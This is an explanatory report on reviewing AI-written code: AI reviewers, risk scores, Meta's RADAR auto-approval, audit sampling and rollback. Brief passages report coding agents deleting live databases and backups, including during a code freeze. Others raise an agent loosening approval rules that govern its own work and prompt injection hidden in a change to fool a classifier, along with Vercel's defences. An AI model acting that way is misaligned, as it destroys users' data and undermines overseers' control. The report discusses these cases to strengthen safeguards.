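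The mixed pair did better partly because the models found different errors. Claude found 56 and GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 in common. Independent reviewers would have had about 24 in common, so the two overlapped more than chance but far from completely. However, on the 29 pieces where the comparison was possible, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 errors, almost as many as the mixed pair's 82. GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer. The study is also small, and Song did not check by hand whether the automatic scoring had matched comments to the right errors.

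Three runs of the same Claude review found 56, 37 and 29 errors. This casts doubt on the claim in *The End of Code Review* that agent reviews are deterministic, meaning they give the same result every time.

In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 review solutions to 116 programming problems. The reviewer could not run the code and had to submit either the original program or a corrected one.

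| Writer | No review | Reviewed by Claude | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% correct | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% correct | 89.7% | 84.5% |

When the two models reviewed each other's work, only one of the pairings improved the results, so using a different model as the reviewer isn't what matters most. Claude's review of GPT-5.5's work fixed 26 programs and broke 5, while GPT-5.5's review of Claude's work fixed 3 and broke 13. Several of the broken programs had worked until the reviewer rewrote them unnecessarily. GPT-5.5 also improved its own work considerably, so a review by the same model can be useful.

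The stronger model was the better reviewer here, whichever model had written the code. A team should therefore choose the reviewer that is best at finding faults. If two candidates are about equally good, it should use one from a different company than the model that wrote the code. The reviewer should comment on the code and leave the rewriting to someone else. Using a different model may help less in future, since Song cites research on more than 350 models in which the more accurate ones made more similar errors.

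### Missing project knowledge

Reviewers can't detect some faults without knowing the rules of the business. Zietsman (2026), in *The Specification as Quality Gate*, planted bugs in short functions and asked AI reviewers to find them without a specification. Claude found all five textbook mistakes, such as a wrong leap-year rule, in every run. It did worse on code that violated only the conventions of a particular industry.

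In the last of his three experiments, Zietsman tested tools built on models from three companies. One function swapped the fuel reserves that aviation rules require for jet and piston aircraft. Google's Gemini found the mistake in all five runs. Claude missed it in all five and each time stated the swapped figures as the correct rule. None of the tools detected a violation of a medical coding rule about which diagnosis can be listed first.

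Tests written from the rules caught every bug, but Zietsman knew where the bugs were when he wrote the tests, which made them easier to catch. The bugs also came from a set designed to test his hypothesis, not from real projects, so the failure rates are weak evidence about ordinary code. But the problem is real, and it is worse inside a company, because a model might have learned an aviation rule from public documents but can't have learned an unpublished refund policy.

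Human reviewers who have worked at the shop for years may know that policy even if nobody has written it down. A team that wants an AI reviewer to apply it has to put it in the repository, in the reviewer's instructions or, better, in a test. Review comments are a good source of such rules. When a person catches a problem that depends on unwritten knowledge, the team can add the rule for the AI reviewer to use next time.

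### Who answers for the change

An AI reviewer can't be responsible for a change that goes wrong. *The End of Code Review* accepts that legal and company rules assume a named person made the decision, and keeps human approval where the law requires it. For other changes, a company could hold the developer who ran the agent responsible, but that person may have neither written nor read the code.

Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that, in public projects, the developer who ran the agent was the only person to examine 40.1% of agents' pull requests, while 21.5% of human-written requests were examined by only one person. A second human reviewer has no stake in finishing the task, and an AI reviewer that can't block a merge is a poor substitute if the developer is in a hurry.

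Projects do not seem to be abandoning human review, however. In mid-2025, over 50% of agents' merged requests had not been reviewed by a person. By early 2026, that share had fallen towards the rate for people's own requests, which held steady at about 14%. Agarwal and colleagues caution that some of these trends reverse under other equally reasonable definitions, for example depending on whether the developer who ran the agent counts as an author or a reviewer. After analysing thousands of articles and forum discussions, they conclude that AI can make review better or worse, depending on the expertise of the people involved and how the team organizes the work.

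### Testing a reviewer before relying on it

Published estimates of the share of faults an AI reviewer catches range from 8% to 55% and come from other people's code, so a team needs to measure this on its own code. The most informative test uses past faults. The team lists bugs and incidents from the last year or two, finds the pull request that introduced each one, and gives the AI reviewer that request and the repository as it was then, with no access to the later fix. Someone then checks whether the reviewer identified the actual fault, since it might object to a bad change for an irrelevant reason.

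Human reviewers missed all of these faults, so the result shows how much the AI reviewer would add to human review and already accounts for any blind spots they share. If it finds a third of the example team's past escaped defects, the share that the best reviewers found in *CR-Bench-v2*, adding it should reduce escaped defects from 1.6 a week to about 1.1. The team should also include changes that caused no trouble, preferably in realistic proportions, to see how many false alarms people would have to handle.

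If a team has too few past faults to test with, or they don't include the ones it fears most, it can plant some, a method known as seeding. An engineer copies real changes and adds a fault to each, such as a missing permission check or a violation of the refund policy, in a test copy that nobody can merge by accident. Small clues can spoil the test. In Zietsman's experiment, one tool found a bug in all five runs, but in only two after he removed an unused line of code that hinted at it. Planted faults also tend to be neater than real ones, so the team should report results for planted and past faults separately.

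An organization can run a blind comparison of its AI and human reviewers by having both examine the same new changes without seeing each other's comments. Someone then removes the names, puts the comments in a common format and asks engineers who know the code to judge them. If people have already read the AI's comments, their reviews are no longer independent. At OpenHands, 85% of human reviews came after the AI reviewer had commented.

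At least two people should judge each comment. When three expert developers classified 60 AI comments for Pereira and colleagues, agreement between pairs ranged from 0.48 to 0.75. A team adding an AI reviewer also shouldn't use the human comments as the answer key, because it mainly wants the AI to find what people miss. *SWE-PRBench* (2026) scores AI reviewers on 350 pull requests against what human reviewers wrote at the time, which is a good test of whether a model notices the same things people do.

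The number of faults in any of these tests limits what the test can establish. Thirty are enough to rule out a poor reviewer, but too few to choose between two good ones. If a reviewer finds 18 of 30, its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 75%. If it finds 60 of 100, the range narrows to 50% to 69%.

The team should keep its test set out of the AI reviewer's instructions and rerun the test whenever the vendor changes the model. Once the reviewer is in use, the team can add new escaped defects to the set. These will gradually make the test harder, because each one got past both the people and the AI reviewer.

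## Approving low-risk changes without a human reader

A team that has measured what its AI reviewer catches can consider auto-approval, which means merging changes that meet stated conditions without a person reading them. This recently became much easier to set up. GitHub's Copilot can now approve pull requests as well as review them, according to *GitHub Puts Copilot in the Approval Seat for Pull Requests* (Smith, 2026). A small team no longer has to build its own system, but it still has to decide which changes don't need a human reader.

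The benefit of reading a change depends on how likely it is to be faulty, how likely the reader is to notice, and how much damage the fault would do. Suppose a fault in the payment system costs $10,000 on average. At the invented price of $100 for an hour of review and the example team's 60% detection rate, a one-hour reading is worthwhile when the chance of a fault is above

$100 ÷ (0.6 × $10,000) = 1.7%

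For an internal dashboard where a fault costs $500, the chance of a fault would have to be above 33% to justify reading the change. At the example team's average fault rate of 10%, people should read the payment change and could approve the dashboard change without reading it.

### Estimating which changes are risky

A risk score is a model's estimate of how likely a change is to cause harm, which for Meta's Diff Risk Score means a serious failure in the company's services. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) compares an older and a newer version of the score. The older one combines about a dozen facts, such as how many files the change touches, how experienced its author is, and whether those files have been involved in earlier incidents. The newer one is a language model that Meta trained on past changes labelled by whether they had caused an incident.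 Its inputs are the change's title, test plan and code.

The researchers tested both versions on 181,052 later changes, of which 305 had caused incidents. The 10% of changes that the older version rated riskiest included 27.9% of those 305, compared with 42.3% for the newer version. For the riskiest 50%, the figures were 84.6% and 88.5%.

Incidents are so rare that, even with the newer version, only about 1 in 140 flagged changes had caused one. Engineers therefore have good reason to ask why a change was flagged. Liu, Jabre and colleagues (2026), in *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes*, had the tool highlight the two blocks of code that the model gave most weight. The highlights made up about a quarter of the changed lines, and in 54% of cases they covered the lines that experts blamed for an outage.

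Few companies have nearly 2,000 past incidents to train a model on, as Meta did. A simpler method is to have experts list the folders where mistakes are most dangerous. Meta used to do this when it restricted changes during busy periods. *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale* (Mockus, Abreu and colleagues, 2025) checked those lists against past incidents. The lists would have flagged 27.3% of changes and caught 38% of incidents, only moderately better than picking changes at random. A model that scored individual changes would have caught 60.8% of incidents while flagging the same number of changes.

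A team can also ask a general-purpose language model to judge each change. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (Kurup, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 2,980 changes at Amazon's Prime Video, 5% of which had caused incidents. Given six labelled examples, Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged roughly a quarter of the changes and caught 78% of the risky ones. A conventional model built on measurements of the code caught 79% while flagging only about 4% of the changes.

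That second result is probably too good to expect elsewhere. The model had only 149 risky changes to learn from, and the test may have let it learn from changes newer than the ones it was judging, which Meta's test did not allow. A more useful finding is that code complexity was a much better guide to risk than the number of lines changed, which was a poor one. Many auto-approval rules rely on size, so they will let through a one-line mistake in the billing code.

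### How many faults sorting catches

Suppose the example team's agents produce 400 changes a week, of which 40 are faulty, and people read only 40 changes. An optimistic score might put 60% of the faulty changes in the riskiest tenth. The 40 flagged changes would then contain 24 faults, and readers would catch

24 × 0.6 = 14.4

The table compares this with other ways of choosing what to read.

| How the team picks its 40 changes | Faults among them | Caught | Escaped |
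|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | 2.4 | 37.6 |
| Score as good as Meta's older version | 11.2 | 6.7 | 33.3 |
| Score as good as Meta's newer version | 16.9 | 10.2 | 29.8 |
| Optimistic score | 24 | 14.4 | 25.6 |
| Perfect score | 40 | 24 | 16 |

Sorting changes by risk score lets people catch several times as many faults in the same reading time. But even with the optimistic score, nearly 26 faults still escape each week, compared with 1.6 at the team's original output. The rows for Meta's scores are also favorable estimates, because Meta trained the scores to predict incidents and they may be worse at finding ordinary faults. Even a perfect score would let 16 faults escape each week, because it only determines which changes people read, and people miss 40% of the faults in those changes.

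Sorting works much better for a team that is only moderately overloaded. Suppose the team produces 80 changes a week, 8 of them faulty, and has a risk score as good as Meta's newer version. If people read the riskier 40, their load is 0.8. Those 40 contain about 7.1 faults, of which readers catch 4.2, so 3.8 of the original 8 escape. If the team had time to read all 80, 3.2 would escape. Leaving half the changes unread therefore lets through about one extra fault every two weeks.

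With 400 changes, approving the safest half would still leave 200 to read in 50 hours. To bring the load down to 1, the team would have to leave seven in every eight changes unread, including many scored as fairly risky.

### The gates in Meta's RADAR

Meta used to require a review of every code change, "without exception" (Meta, 2022). By 2026 it had far more code to review. Over a year, the number of lines per change merged by a person rose 105.9%, and the number of changes per developer rose 51%. Meta attributes over 80% of the rise in changes to agents. If both increases applied to the same developers, each was submitting about three times as much code (2.059 × 1.51 ≈ 3.1). Meanwhile, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours was falling.

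In May 2026, Meta described its response, a system called RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review). A change can land without a human reader only if it passes a series of gates. If it fails any of them, it goes to a person.

The first gate checks where a change comes from. Some changes come from programs that make the same fixed edit in many places. People approve such a program once, and its changes then skip the risk score and the AI reviewer. Other changes come from agents that follow a runbook, a set of instructions for a recurring job. RADAR checks each runbook's record over the previous 60 days, and Meta admits only sources whose changes have landed safely and rarely been reverted or disputed. Each runbook also has a daily cap of between 10 and 2,000 changes, which limits the damage if the runbook starts to go wrong.

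RADAR then checks whether the change is eligible. It excludes unfinished changes, changes that a reviewer has already rejected, and changes without acceptable test results. It also excludes open-source code, anything covered by the Sarbanes–Oxley Act (a US law on financial reporting), and changes that contain certain phrases or touch certain kinds of file.

The change then needs a low enough risk score. The limit depends on who or what wrote it.

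| Source of the change | Which changes qualify by risk score | Main conditions besides the score |
|---|---|---|
| Program that makes a fixed edit | All | People have approved the program |
| Agent following a runbook with an established safety record | Safest 50% | 60-day record, daily cap, AI reviewer |
| Other runbooks and AI tools | Safest 20% | AI reviewer |
| Person | Safest 5% by default | Job or experience, on-call team, AI reviewer |

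Organizations within Meta can set their own limits. One has loosened the score limit for automated changes so much that it relies on the AI reviewer instead.

The AI reviewer then looks for signs of safety or risk in the code. Deleting unused code, adding tests and improving error messages are typical safe changes. A person has to review the change if it alters business logic that needs human judgement or if the model finds any sign of risk. To approve a change, the model must also rate its confidence at 8 out of 10 or higher for every part of it. This is the model's own rating, so a score of 8 doesn't mean that 80% of its approvals are right.

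A final set of automated checks follows the AI review. If an agent's change passes, RADAR waits for a set period before landing it, so that a person can still reject it. RADAR can also restrict landings to certain hours.

Changes by people follow a slightly different process. A change that passes the first set of checks can land at once, with a colleague reading it afterwards. If it also passes a stricter set, nobody has to read it at all. The author can always choose to wait for a human reviewer.

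Meta is stricter with people than with agents, but reviewers elsewhere tend to be stricter with AI. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, respondents were less willing to accept a change without further explanation if AI had written it, even when the automated tests had passed. This was true for all eight types of change the survey covered. For changes that affect performance, 23% were willing when a person had written the code and 12% when AI had.

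Meta's looser threshold for runbooks makes sense because a runbook does one narrow job repeatedly, so its record is a good guide to its next change, whereas a developer's next change could be almost anything. Code that a developer writes with an agent's help may also count as the developer's own, and so face the stricter limit. A team that applied the looser threshold to every change an agent writes would not have Meta's reason for using it.

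### How much of RADAR's safety comes from selection

RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and landed 331,720 of them by the time Meta published its results. The changes it reviewed had one-third the revert rate and one-fiftieth the production incident rate of other changes.

Meta chose these changes because they looked safe, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of removing the human reader. The risk score alone could explain much of the difference. In Abreu and colleagues' test, done when people still reviewed every change, the half scored safest contained 11.5% of the incidents, about an eighth as many as the other half (11.5 ÷ 88.5 = 0.13). RADAR also excludes sensitive files, unproven runbooks and difficult business logic, which could plausibly account for the rest.

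The absolute number of incidents is more informative. About two in a thousand changes at Meta cause outages, according to Liu and colleagues. A fiftieth of that rate would be one in 25,000, or roughly 21 incidents among all the changes RADAR reviewed. Meta's experts examined each incident and apparently judged that a human reviewer would have caught none of them. If they were right, having people read more than 300,000 changes would have prevented almost no incidents.

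The revert rate, a third of the rate elsewhere, is less impressive, probably because Meta trained the score to predict incidents and many reverts are for smaller faults. It is the more relevant figure for a team that worries about ordinary bugs. It may also be too low, because Meta divides by all the changes that RADAR reviewed, including about 200,000 that it didn't land. If every revert came from a change that RADAR landed, the rate per landed change would be 1.6 times as high, or just over half the rate elsewhere.

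Meta also loosened the risk threshold from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%, after which RADAR approved 60.3% of eligible changes. Meta concludes that this increased approvals without making releases less safe. But it doesn't give the approval, revert or incident rates from before it loosened the threshold, and its safety figures combine the two periods. The newly admitted changes could be several times as fault-prone as the earlier ones without raising the combined rate much.

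Meta reports that RADAR reduced the median time to close a change by "over 330%", which is impossible because a time can't fall by more than 100%. Perhaps the changes that people reviewed took 330% longer, or 4.3 times as long, which would make the reduction 77%. Meta also reports that the median time in review was 35% shorter.

A convincing test would send human reviewers a random half of the changes that pass every gate. Vercel, a web-hosting company, compared low-risk changes with each other in *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* (Phamous, Taylor and Dodds, 2026). It found no reverts among 671 changes that skipped review and two among 513 that people reviewed. The groups weren't random, because engineers could still ask for a review, and two reverts are too few to show a difference. Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* reports that people reverted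 AI-written code about a tenth as often as human-written code. Vercel's comparison is fairer, because Intercom did not match the changes for difficulty or risk.

### Auto-approval at Assembled

Assembled, which sells customer support software, is much smaller than Meta and has no risk score trained on past incidents. Its co-founder describes its system in Wang (2026), *Code review bottlenecks*. After its engineers adopted agents, the median wait for a first review rose from 3.5 hours in December 2025 to over 16 hours in May 2026. The engineers were opening many more pull requests but merging only slightly more.

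Assembled first auto-approved changes that affected only tests. This was safe but covered just a handful of changes each week. Assembled then built a reviewer that runs OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code separately on each change. A third agent reads both reviews and applies the company's policy. To qualify for automatic approval, a change must be under 1,000 lines, have a good description and evidence that it works, and follow patterns already in the codebase. It can't touch authentication, billing or permissions.

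In the three weeks after the full launch, the system approved 43% of merged changes. Merges rose to 2.4 times their level before agents, while reverts stayed at 0.8% of changes and weekly bug reports fell by 27%. Each review attempt cost about $3.57, so 400 attempts would cost the example team about $1,430 a week, the same as about 14 hours of human review at $100 an hour.

If 57% of merges at Assembled needed human approval and merges were at 2.4 times the old level, people were still approving about 1.4 times as many changes as before agents (0.57 × 2.4 = 1.37). Yet large changes, which the system usually didn't approve, merged 3.5 times as often. Wang suggests that reviewers could concentrate better once they no longer had to review the small, routine changes. At Vercel, the wait for a first review of large, high-risk changes also fell, from 24.7 hours to 9.

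These results are encouraging, but three weeks isn't long enough to learn how many faults got through. A steady revert rate at 2.4 times the volume also means 2.4 times as many reverts. Wang acknowledges that the period was short and that the auto-reviewer did not cause all of the improvement.

### Setting a threshold

A team should start by listing the changes that always need a human reader, whatever their score. For the online shop, these would include changes to payments, refunds, permissions and stored passwords, and anything that deletes customer data. The list should also include changes to the approval rules, because otherwise an agent could loosen the rules that apply to its own work.

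The next step is to score last year's changes using only what the team knew when each one merged. If the changes the team plans to approve without a human reader contain many of the year's known faults, the score isn't good enough. This test takes little work and will rule out a bad score before anyone depends on it.

The team can then run the system without letting it approve anything. For about three weeks, Vercel's classifier silently labelled changes as low or high risk while people reviewed all of them as before. Engineers then saw the labels and could mark them as wrong. Low-risk changes merged without a reader only after that. A silent period works well for exposing obvious mistakes, such as a password change labelled low risk, but it can't measure a low fault rate because readers find too few faults. If the example team labels half of its 40 weekly changes as low risk and that half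 contains 11.5% of the faults, readers will find about one fault a month in it.

Before turning on auto-approval, the team should write down what would make it stop. Any limit on reverts should start from the usual rate for the kind of change it covers. Vercel planned to end its trial if reverts exceeded 5.1%, three times its usual rate for all changes. That limit is too loose for the low-risk group, where people had reverted only 0.39% of the changes they reviewed, because reverts could have risen thirteenfold without reaching it. Vercel also checked the unread changes against a more useful limit of 1%.

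The first threshold can be narrow, but it should let through enough changes to make a difference. Assembled's trial users found the initial policy far too strict, and engineers who get rejected twice tend to stop using such a system. The team that owned the policy checked every decision during the trial, which let it relax the rules that added little safety. A team could start with RADAR's arrangement for human authors, in which a change can merge at once and a colleague reads it later. This would save waiting time while the team learns, though someone would still have to read every change.

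### Widening and withdrawing it

When a team raises its risk threshold so that more changes skip human review, it should track the newly included changes separately. Suppose people revert 1 in 1,000 of the safest 25% of changes and 5 in 1,000 of the next 25%. If the team approves both groups automatically, the combined rate is 3 in 1,000, which may look acceptable even though changes in the new group are reverted five times as often. With separate records, the team can return the new group to human review and keep approving the first automatically.

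PagerDuty's *Before AI Ships Code, Show Me the Receipts* (2026) proposes keeping separate records for 50 groups of changes, one for each combination of ten types of work and five levels of impact. An agent could then earn approval for documentation without earning it for database changes. PagerDuty, which sells tools for handling incidents, had not yet let the system merge anything when it published this plan. A small team making 400 changes a week would average only eight per group, so three or four broad groups would be more practical.

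Some reasons to withdraw a threshold are temporary. Meta flagged the riskiest 5% of changes at weekends, when fewer engineers were available to fix failures, and up to 50% at the busiest times of year. After a serious incident in the auto-approved group or a revert rate above the limit, the threshold should stay withdrawn until someone has investigated. A new AI model is a reason to repeat the tests. According to Stark, the software company Ona treats replacing the model as a material change to the policy, and requires a senior manager's approval to change the criteria or the review prompt.

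Withdrawing auto-approval also sends work back to people. If the example team produces 80 changes a week and auto-approves half, ending auto-approval doubles its load from 0.8 to 1.6, and the queue grows by 30 changes a week. A team needs to be able to pause the agents that produce those changes, or reviewers will soon be under pressure to approve them unread anyway.

### How auto-approval goes wrong

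Risk scores become less accurate as the code, the agents and the people change. Abreu and colleagues warn that their scoring model may need regular retraining. A threshold such as "the safest 50%" has another weakness if the team keeps recalculating it from recent changes. If agents take on harder work and every change becomes riskier, half of the changes will still qualify. A fixed cutoff avoids this as long as the scores stay accurate, because fewer changes will fall below it as the work becomes riskier.

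Auto-approval also removes some of the evidence that would reveal the drift. PagerDuty points out that once a group of changes merges automatically, people stop approving or rejecting those changes, so the team no longer learns what a reader would have thought of them. The team can still count reverts, repairs and incidents, and have people read a random sample.

Authors also adapt to the rules. At Assembled, engineers began adding better evidence and breaking large changes into smaller ones so that each would qualify. Most of this was an improvement, but an author can split a risky change until every piece looks safe. The gift card fault, in which one piece recorded pence and another read pounds, could get through this way. The system should therefore assess related changes together and send them all to a person if any of them is high-risk.

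*Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, by Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, describes how authors at Meta responded to the company's risk score in a randomized trial on nearly 16,000 of its riskiest changes. Meta gave half of the changes an extra recommended reviewer and warned authors who tried to land a change without resolving the risk. The share of changes whose final version scored below the high-risk limit rose by 9.6%, authors abandoned 13% more changes, and reviewers' active reading time rose by only 1%. The researchers see the lower scores and abandoned changes as a sign of lower risk. They probably are in many cases, but an author can also learn what lowers a score without making the code safer, and the trial did not measure incidents.

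Someone could also try to fool the model by hiding instructions in the text of a change. Vercel's classifier removes invisible characters, can return only "low" or "high", and never auto-approves changes from authors the company doesn't trust. These measures limit the damage, though Vercel accepts that an attack could still get one bad change approved.

Most teams will have too few incidents to know whether their threshold is safe. Bates reports in *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)* that the messaging company Customer.io had no production incidents from more than 500 AI-approved changes. If 2 in 1,000 changes caused incidents, as at Meta, 500 changes would cause one on average, with a 37% chance of none. Customer.io could easily have had this record even if its AI-approved changes were no safer than Meta's average change.

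As a rule of thumb, if n changes have caused no incidents, the true incident rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 ÷ n. To be reasonably sure that its rate is below 2 in 1,000, a team needs 1,500 auto-approved changes without an incident, which takes about two months at 200 changes a week. Showing that the rate is below 4 in 100,000 would take 75,000 changes without an incident, or more than seven years at the same pace. Reverts and bug reports are more common than incidents and give an earlier warning, but they may be a poor guide to the worst failures.

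A long clean record can't rule out a rare fault that does enormous damage. The only rollback involving an incident during Vercel's trial came from a change to how the site redirects visitors, which the classifier had flagged as high-risk and a person had approved. The classifier could also give a disastrous change a low risk score. Configuration changes are particularly dangerous because they can be tiny and contain no program code. Meta (2025) lists them as another large source of incidents, and the company has built separate models for them.

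A team should consider whether it could undo a change as well as how likely the change is to fail. A shop can correct a wrong product description in minutes. But if a change might delete order records or charge customers twice, someone should read it even if it has the lowest risk score of the week.

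## Checking after release: audits, staged rollout and rollback

Some faults will get past every check a team makes before release. The team can estimate how common these faults are by auditing a random sample of released changes. It can also limit how many people each fault affects by releasing changes gradually and keeping a quick way to undo them.

### What a clean audit record establishes

Suppose a share p of released changes is faulty. A randomly chosen change is sound with probability 1 − p, so the chance that n audits in a row find nothing is

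(1 − p)ⁿ

The highest fault rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that makes this chance 5%. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np is about 3 and

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If n random audits find no faults, the team can be 95% confident that its fault rate is below about 3/n. If the true rate were at or above that limit, all n audits would find no faults no more than one time in 20. This rule of thumb, called the rule of three, also gives an upper limit for the incident rate among auto-approved changes.

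If 300 audited changes have no faults, that supports a fault rate under 1%. This limit is the same whether the team released 4,000 changes or 400,000, though it is somewhat lower if the sample is a large part of the total. An audit program therefore needs no extra hours as agents produce more, unlike a policy of reading everything.

At ten audits a week, 300 audits take 30 weeks, and by then the team may have replaced the AI model that wrote the changes. If it switched models halfway through, only 150 of the audits are evidence about the new one, and 150 clean audits support an upper limit of 2% on its fault rate. Showing that a fault occurs in fewer than one change in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean audits, or nearly 58 years at the same pace.

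Most teams won't get a clean record. With one fault in 300 audits, the limit rises to about 1.6%, and with two it is 2.1%. The example team averages 1.6 faults in the 40 changes it releases each week, a rate of 4%. If its auditor caught every fault, the chance of 300 clean audits would be about one in 200,000, so a long clean record would be a reason to doubt the auditor.

Harold Dodge and Harry Romig developed acceptance sampling at Bell Labs, starting in the 1920s, as a way to judge a batch of manufactured goods from a random sample. A buyer accepts the batch if the sample contains no more than a set number of defective items and rejects it otherwise. The method became common during the Second World War. It is especially useful when testing an item destroys it, as with ammunition.

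The method's assumptions are harder to meet with software than with shells from one production line. The sample has to be random, so a computer should draw it from the full list of released changes, including those from automated accounts. If auditors pick the changes that look interesting, or authors know beforehand which ones will be audited, the result doesn't apply to the unaudited changes. The process also has to be stable, so the count should start again after the introduction of a new model or a new kind of task for the old one, since either can change the fault rate.

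### Correcting for an imperfect auditor

The rule of three also assumes that the auditor recognises every fault. If the auditor catches only a share d of them, each audit finds a fault with probability d × p, and the limit becomes

p ≈ 3 ÷ (d × n)

At the example team's 60% detection rate, 300 clean audits support a limit of 1.7%, not 1%. A 1% limit takes 500 clean audits, or 50 weeks.

When audits do find faults, the team can correct the estimate in the same way. If auditors find faults in 6% of changes and catch 60% of them, the true rate is about 10%. False alarms push the estimate in the other direction. If auditors wrongly object to a share f of sound changes, the share they report as faulty is d × p + f × (1 − p), which rearranges to

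p = (share reported − f) ÷ (d − f)

With 8% reported, d at 60% and f at 2%, the true rate is 0.06 ÷ 0.58, or about 10.3%.

The 60% is probably too high for changes that someone has already read, because the remaining faults are the kind readers tend to miss. An auditor therefore needs some advantage over the original reviewer, such as more time, a chance to run the program, or the error logs and complaints since release. The team can estimate d by slipping in changes with known faults, as it would to test an AI reviewer.

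Auditors can also misunderstand what they see. *Soei* (2026), a study of coding agents, used rules to classify whether an agent had independently checked its own work. For each version of the rules, the first author drew 30 labelled episodes at random and looked at what the agent had done after its last edit. In the first audit, the author dismissed some short import checks because they didn't look like tests, though they were one of the main ways these agents checked their work. Later, the author mistook a command that copied a script to a server for one that ran it. The author revised the rules as these errors were found, reran every version on the whole collection, and corrected the final estimate for the errors that remained. A sample of 30 was enough to expose bad rules, but 30 clean results would only have shown that the error rate was below about 10%.

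Ten one-hour audits a week would use all ten of the example team's spare hours and raise its load to 1. But audits can wait more easily than authors with open requests. The team can draw its sample on schedule and do the audits in quieter weeks, as long as it doesn't drop the difficult ones.

### Releasing to a few users first

In a staged rollout, a team gives a new version to a small share of its users, watches for problems, and then widens the release in steps. Suppose the online shop takes 10,000 orders an hour, and a new version double-charges one customer in 50.

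| Release | Orders exposed | Customers charged twice |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of users for one hour | 100 | 2 |
| Everyone for a day | 240,000 | 4,800 |

The small release exposes 2,400 times fewer orders, but this helps only if the fault shows up and someone notices. With 100 orders, there is an 87% chance that at least one customer is charged twice. If the fault affected only one order in 1,000, the chance would be about 10%, and the shop would probably go ahead with the full release.

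The rule of three applies here too, so the shop needs about 3,000 orders for a 95% chance of seeing the rarer fault at least once. It can get them by releasing the change to 1% of users for 30 hours or to 10% for three hours. Either way, the fault double-charges three customers on average. That average is the same for any fault rate, because a rarer fault takes proportionally more orders to give the same chance of seeing it.

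Some faults also depend on the time or the load. The discount code's time-zone fault appeared only from 4 p.m. in California, so a one-hour trial in the morning would have missed it, even if it had included every customer.

Monitoring has to cover more than crashes. A payment system would record a double charge as two successful payments, so the shop would need to track payments per order. A gradual rise in computing use would not show up in an error count or a revert rate. *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (2026) found that engineers reverted AI-written changes less often than human-written ones, but that computing use grew to about 1.31 times its starting level for AI-written code and 1.25 times for human code.

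With automatic rollback, the monitoring system reinstalls the previous version as soon as errors pass a limit. The limit is hard to set for a small first stage. If 1% of payments normally fail, a first stage of 100 orders will include one failure on average, but about 2% of the time it will include four or more. A team that releases 400 changes a week separately, and rolls back at four failures, would therefore undo about eight sound releases a week.

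A team can't release 400 changes separately in a week if each spends an hour alone in the first stage, because a week has only 168 hours. Several changes have to overlap, and when errors rise, the team must work out which change caused them. A feature switch helps by turning one part of a program on or off without a new release. The shop could disable gift cards in seconds and leave everything else running. However, each switch adds more behaviour to test, and ten independent switches allow 1,024 combinations, so teams usually remove a switch once they trust the feature.

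### When a fault outlasts the means of undoing it

Microsoft's email and office services failed on 12 November 2026 because of a July update that had passed every release stage. Constantin (2026) reports in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* that the update passed load testing and ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble. The load tests had focused mainly on machines with fewer processor cores, where the fault was less severe.

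According to Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), the fault appeared when planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the Teams messaging service had moved to the same servers, and North American use was at its peak. This combination was within the normal operating range. As servers froze, their traffic moved to healthy ones, which then froze too. Within two hours, more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive.

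Microsoft's usual rollback, staged release and feature switches couldn't quickly reverse a change that was several months old, so engineers had to write a new update that restored the earlier behaviour. The disruption lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes, based on the times in 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*.

A change generally becomes harder to undo as newer work builds on it, so a team should rehearse rollbacks to find out how far back it can go. For the riskiest changes, it may be worth keeping a switch to turn them off through at least one busy season. Staged rollout should also cover configuration, data and automation as well as code. In *The Rollback Is the Product*, paddo (2026) argues that these three triggered the worst outages of the past year, even where the underlying defect was in code.

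### Harms that a rollback can't undo

A rollback restores the old program but doesn't undo what the new one has already done. If a release exposes customers' addresses, rolling it back stops further leaks, but anyone who copied the addresses still has them.

Corrupted records also remain after the faulty code is removed. On 13 November 2026, services at a backup site belonging to Workday, which makes personnel and payroll software, unexpectedly wrote to its live databases and left inconsistent data, according to *Incidents in the news*. Someone has to work out which records are wrong, and restoring an older copy of the database also discards the valid entries made since.

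Backups help only if whatever deletes the live data can't delete them too. *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (Woodruff, 2026) describes a coding agent that deleted a startup's live database and all its volume backups in April 2026, with one command that took nine seconds. In July 2025, an agent made by Replit deleted a customer's live database during a freeze on code changes. Replit then began separating development databases from live ones automatically and added a one-click restore.

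Published claims are difficult to withdraw. If the shop emails 50,000 customers the wrong refund terms, it can send a correction, but some customers will have acted on the first email and the shop may have to honour those terms. Physical effects can be just as hard to undo. On 13 November, the US aviation regulator halted departures nationwide for more than four hours after its telecommunications network became overloaded, possibly because of a newly installed router. Repairing the network could not recover the time passengers had lost. Roda notes in *When nobody checks the work* that nobody has linked either this failure or Microsoft's to AI.

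A team can make some of these actions reversible by delaying their final step. The shop could hold bulk emails for an hour, mark customer records as deleted but keep them for 30 days, and cap the refunds a new version can pay before someone reviews them. When a delay isn't possible, as with access to private data, the team has to check before release.

### Outages linked to AI

It is hard to find a major outage that anyone has firmly traced to AI-written code. Woodruff expects unread AI code to cause serious failures but concedes that he can't point to one. An engineer interviewed by Chen and Stratton blamed AI-generated commits for outages, but spoke anonymously.

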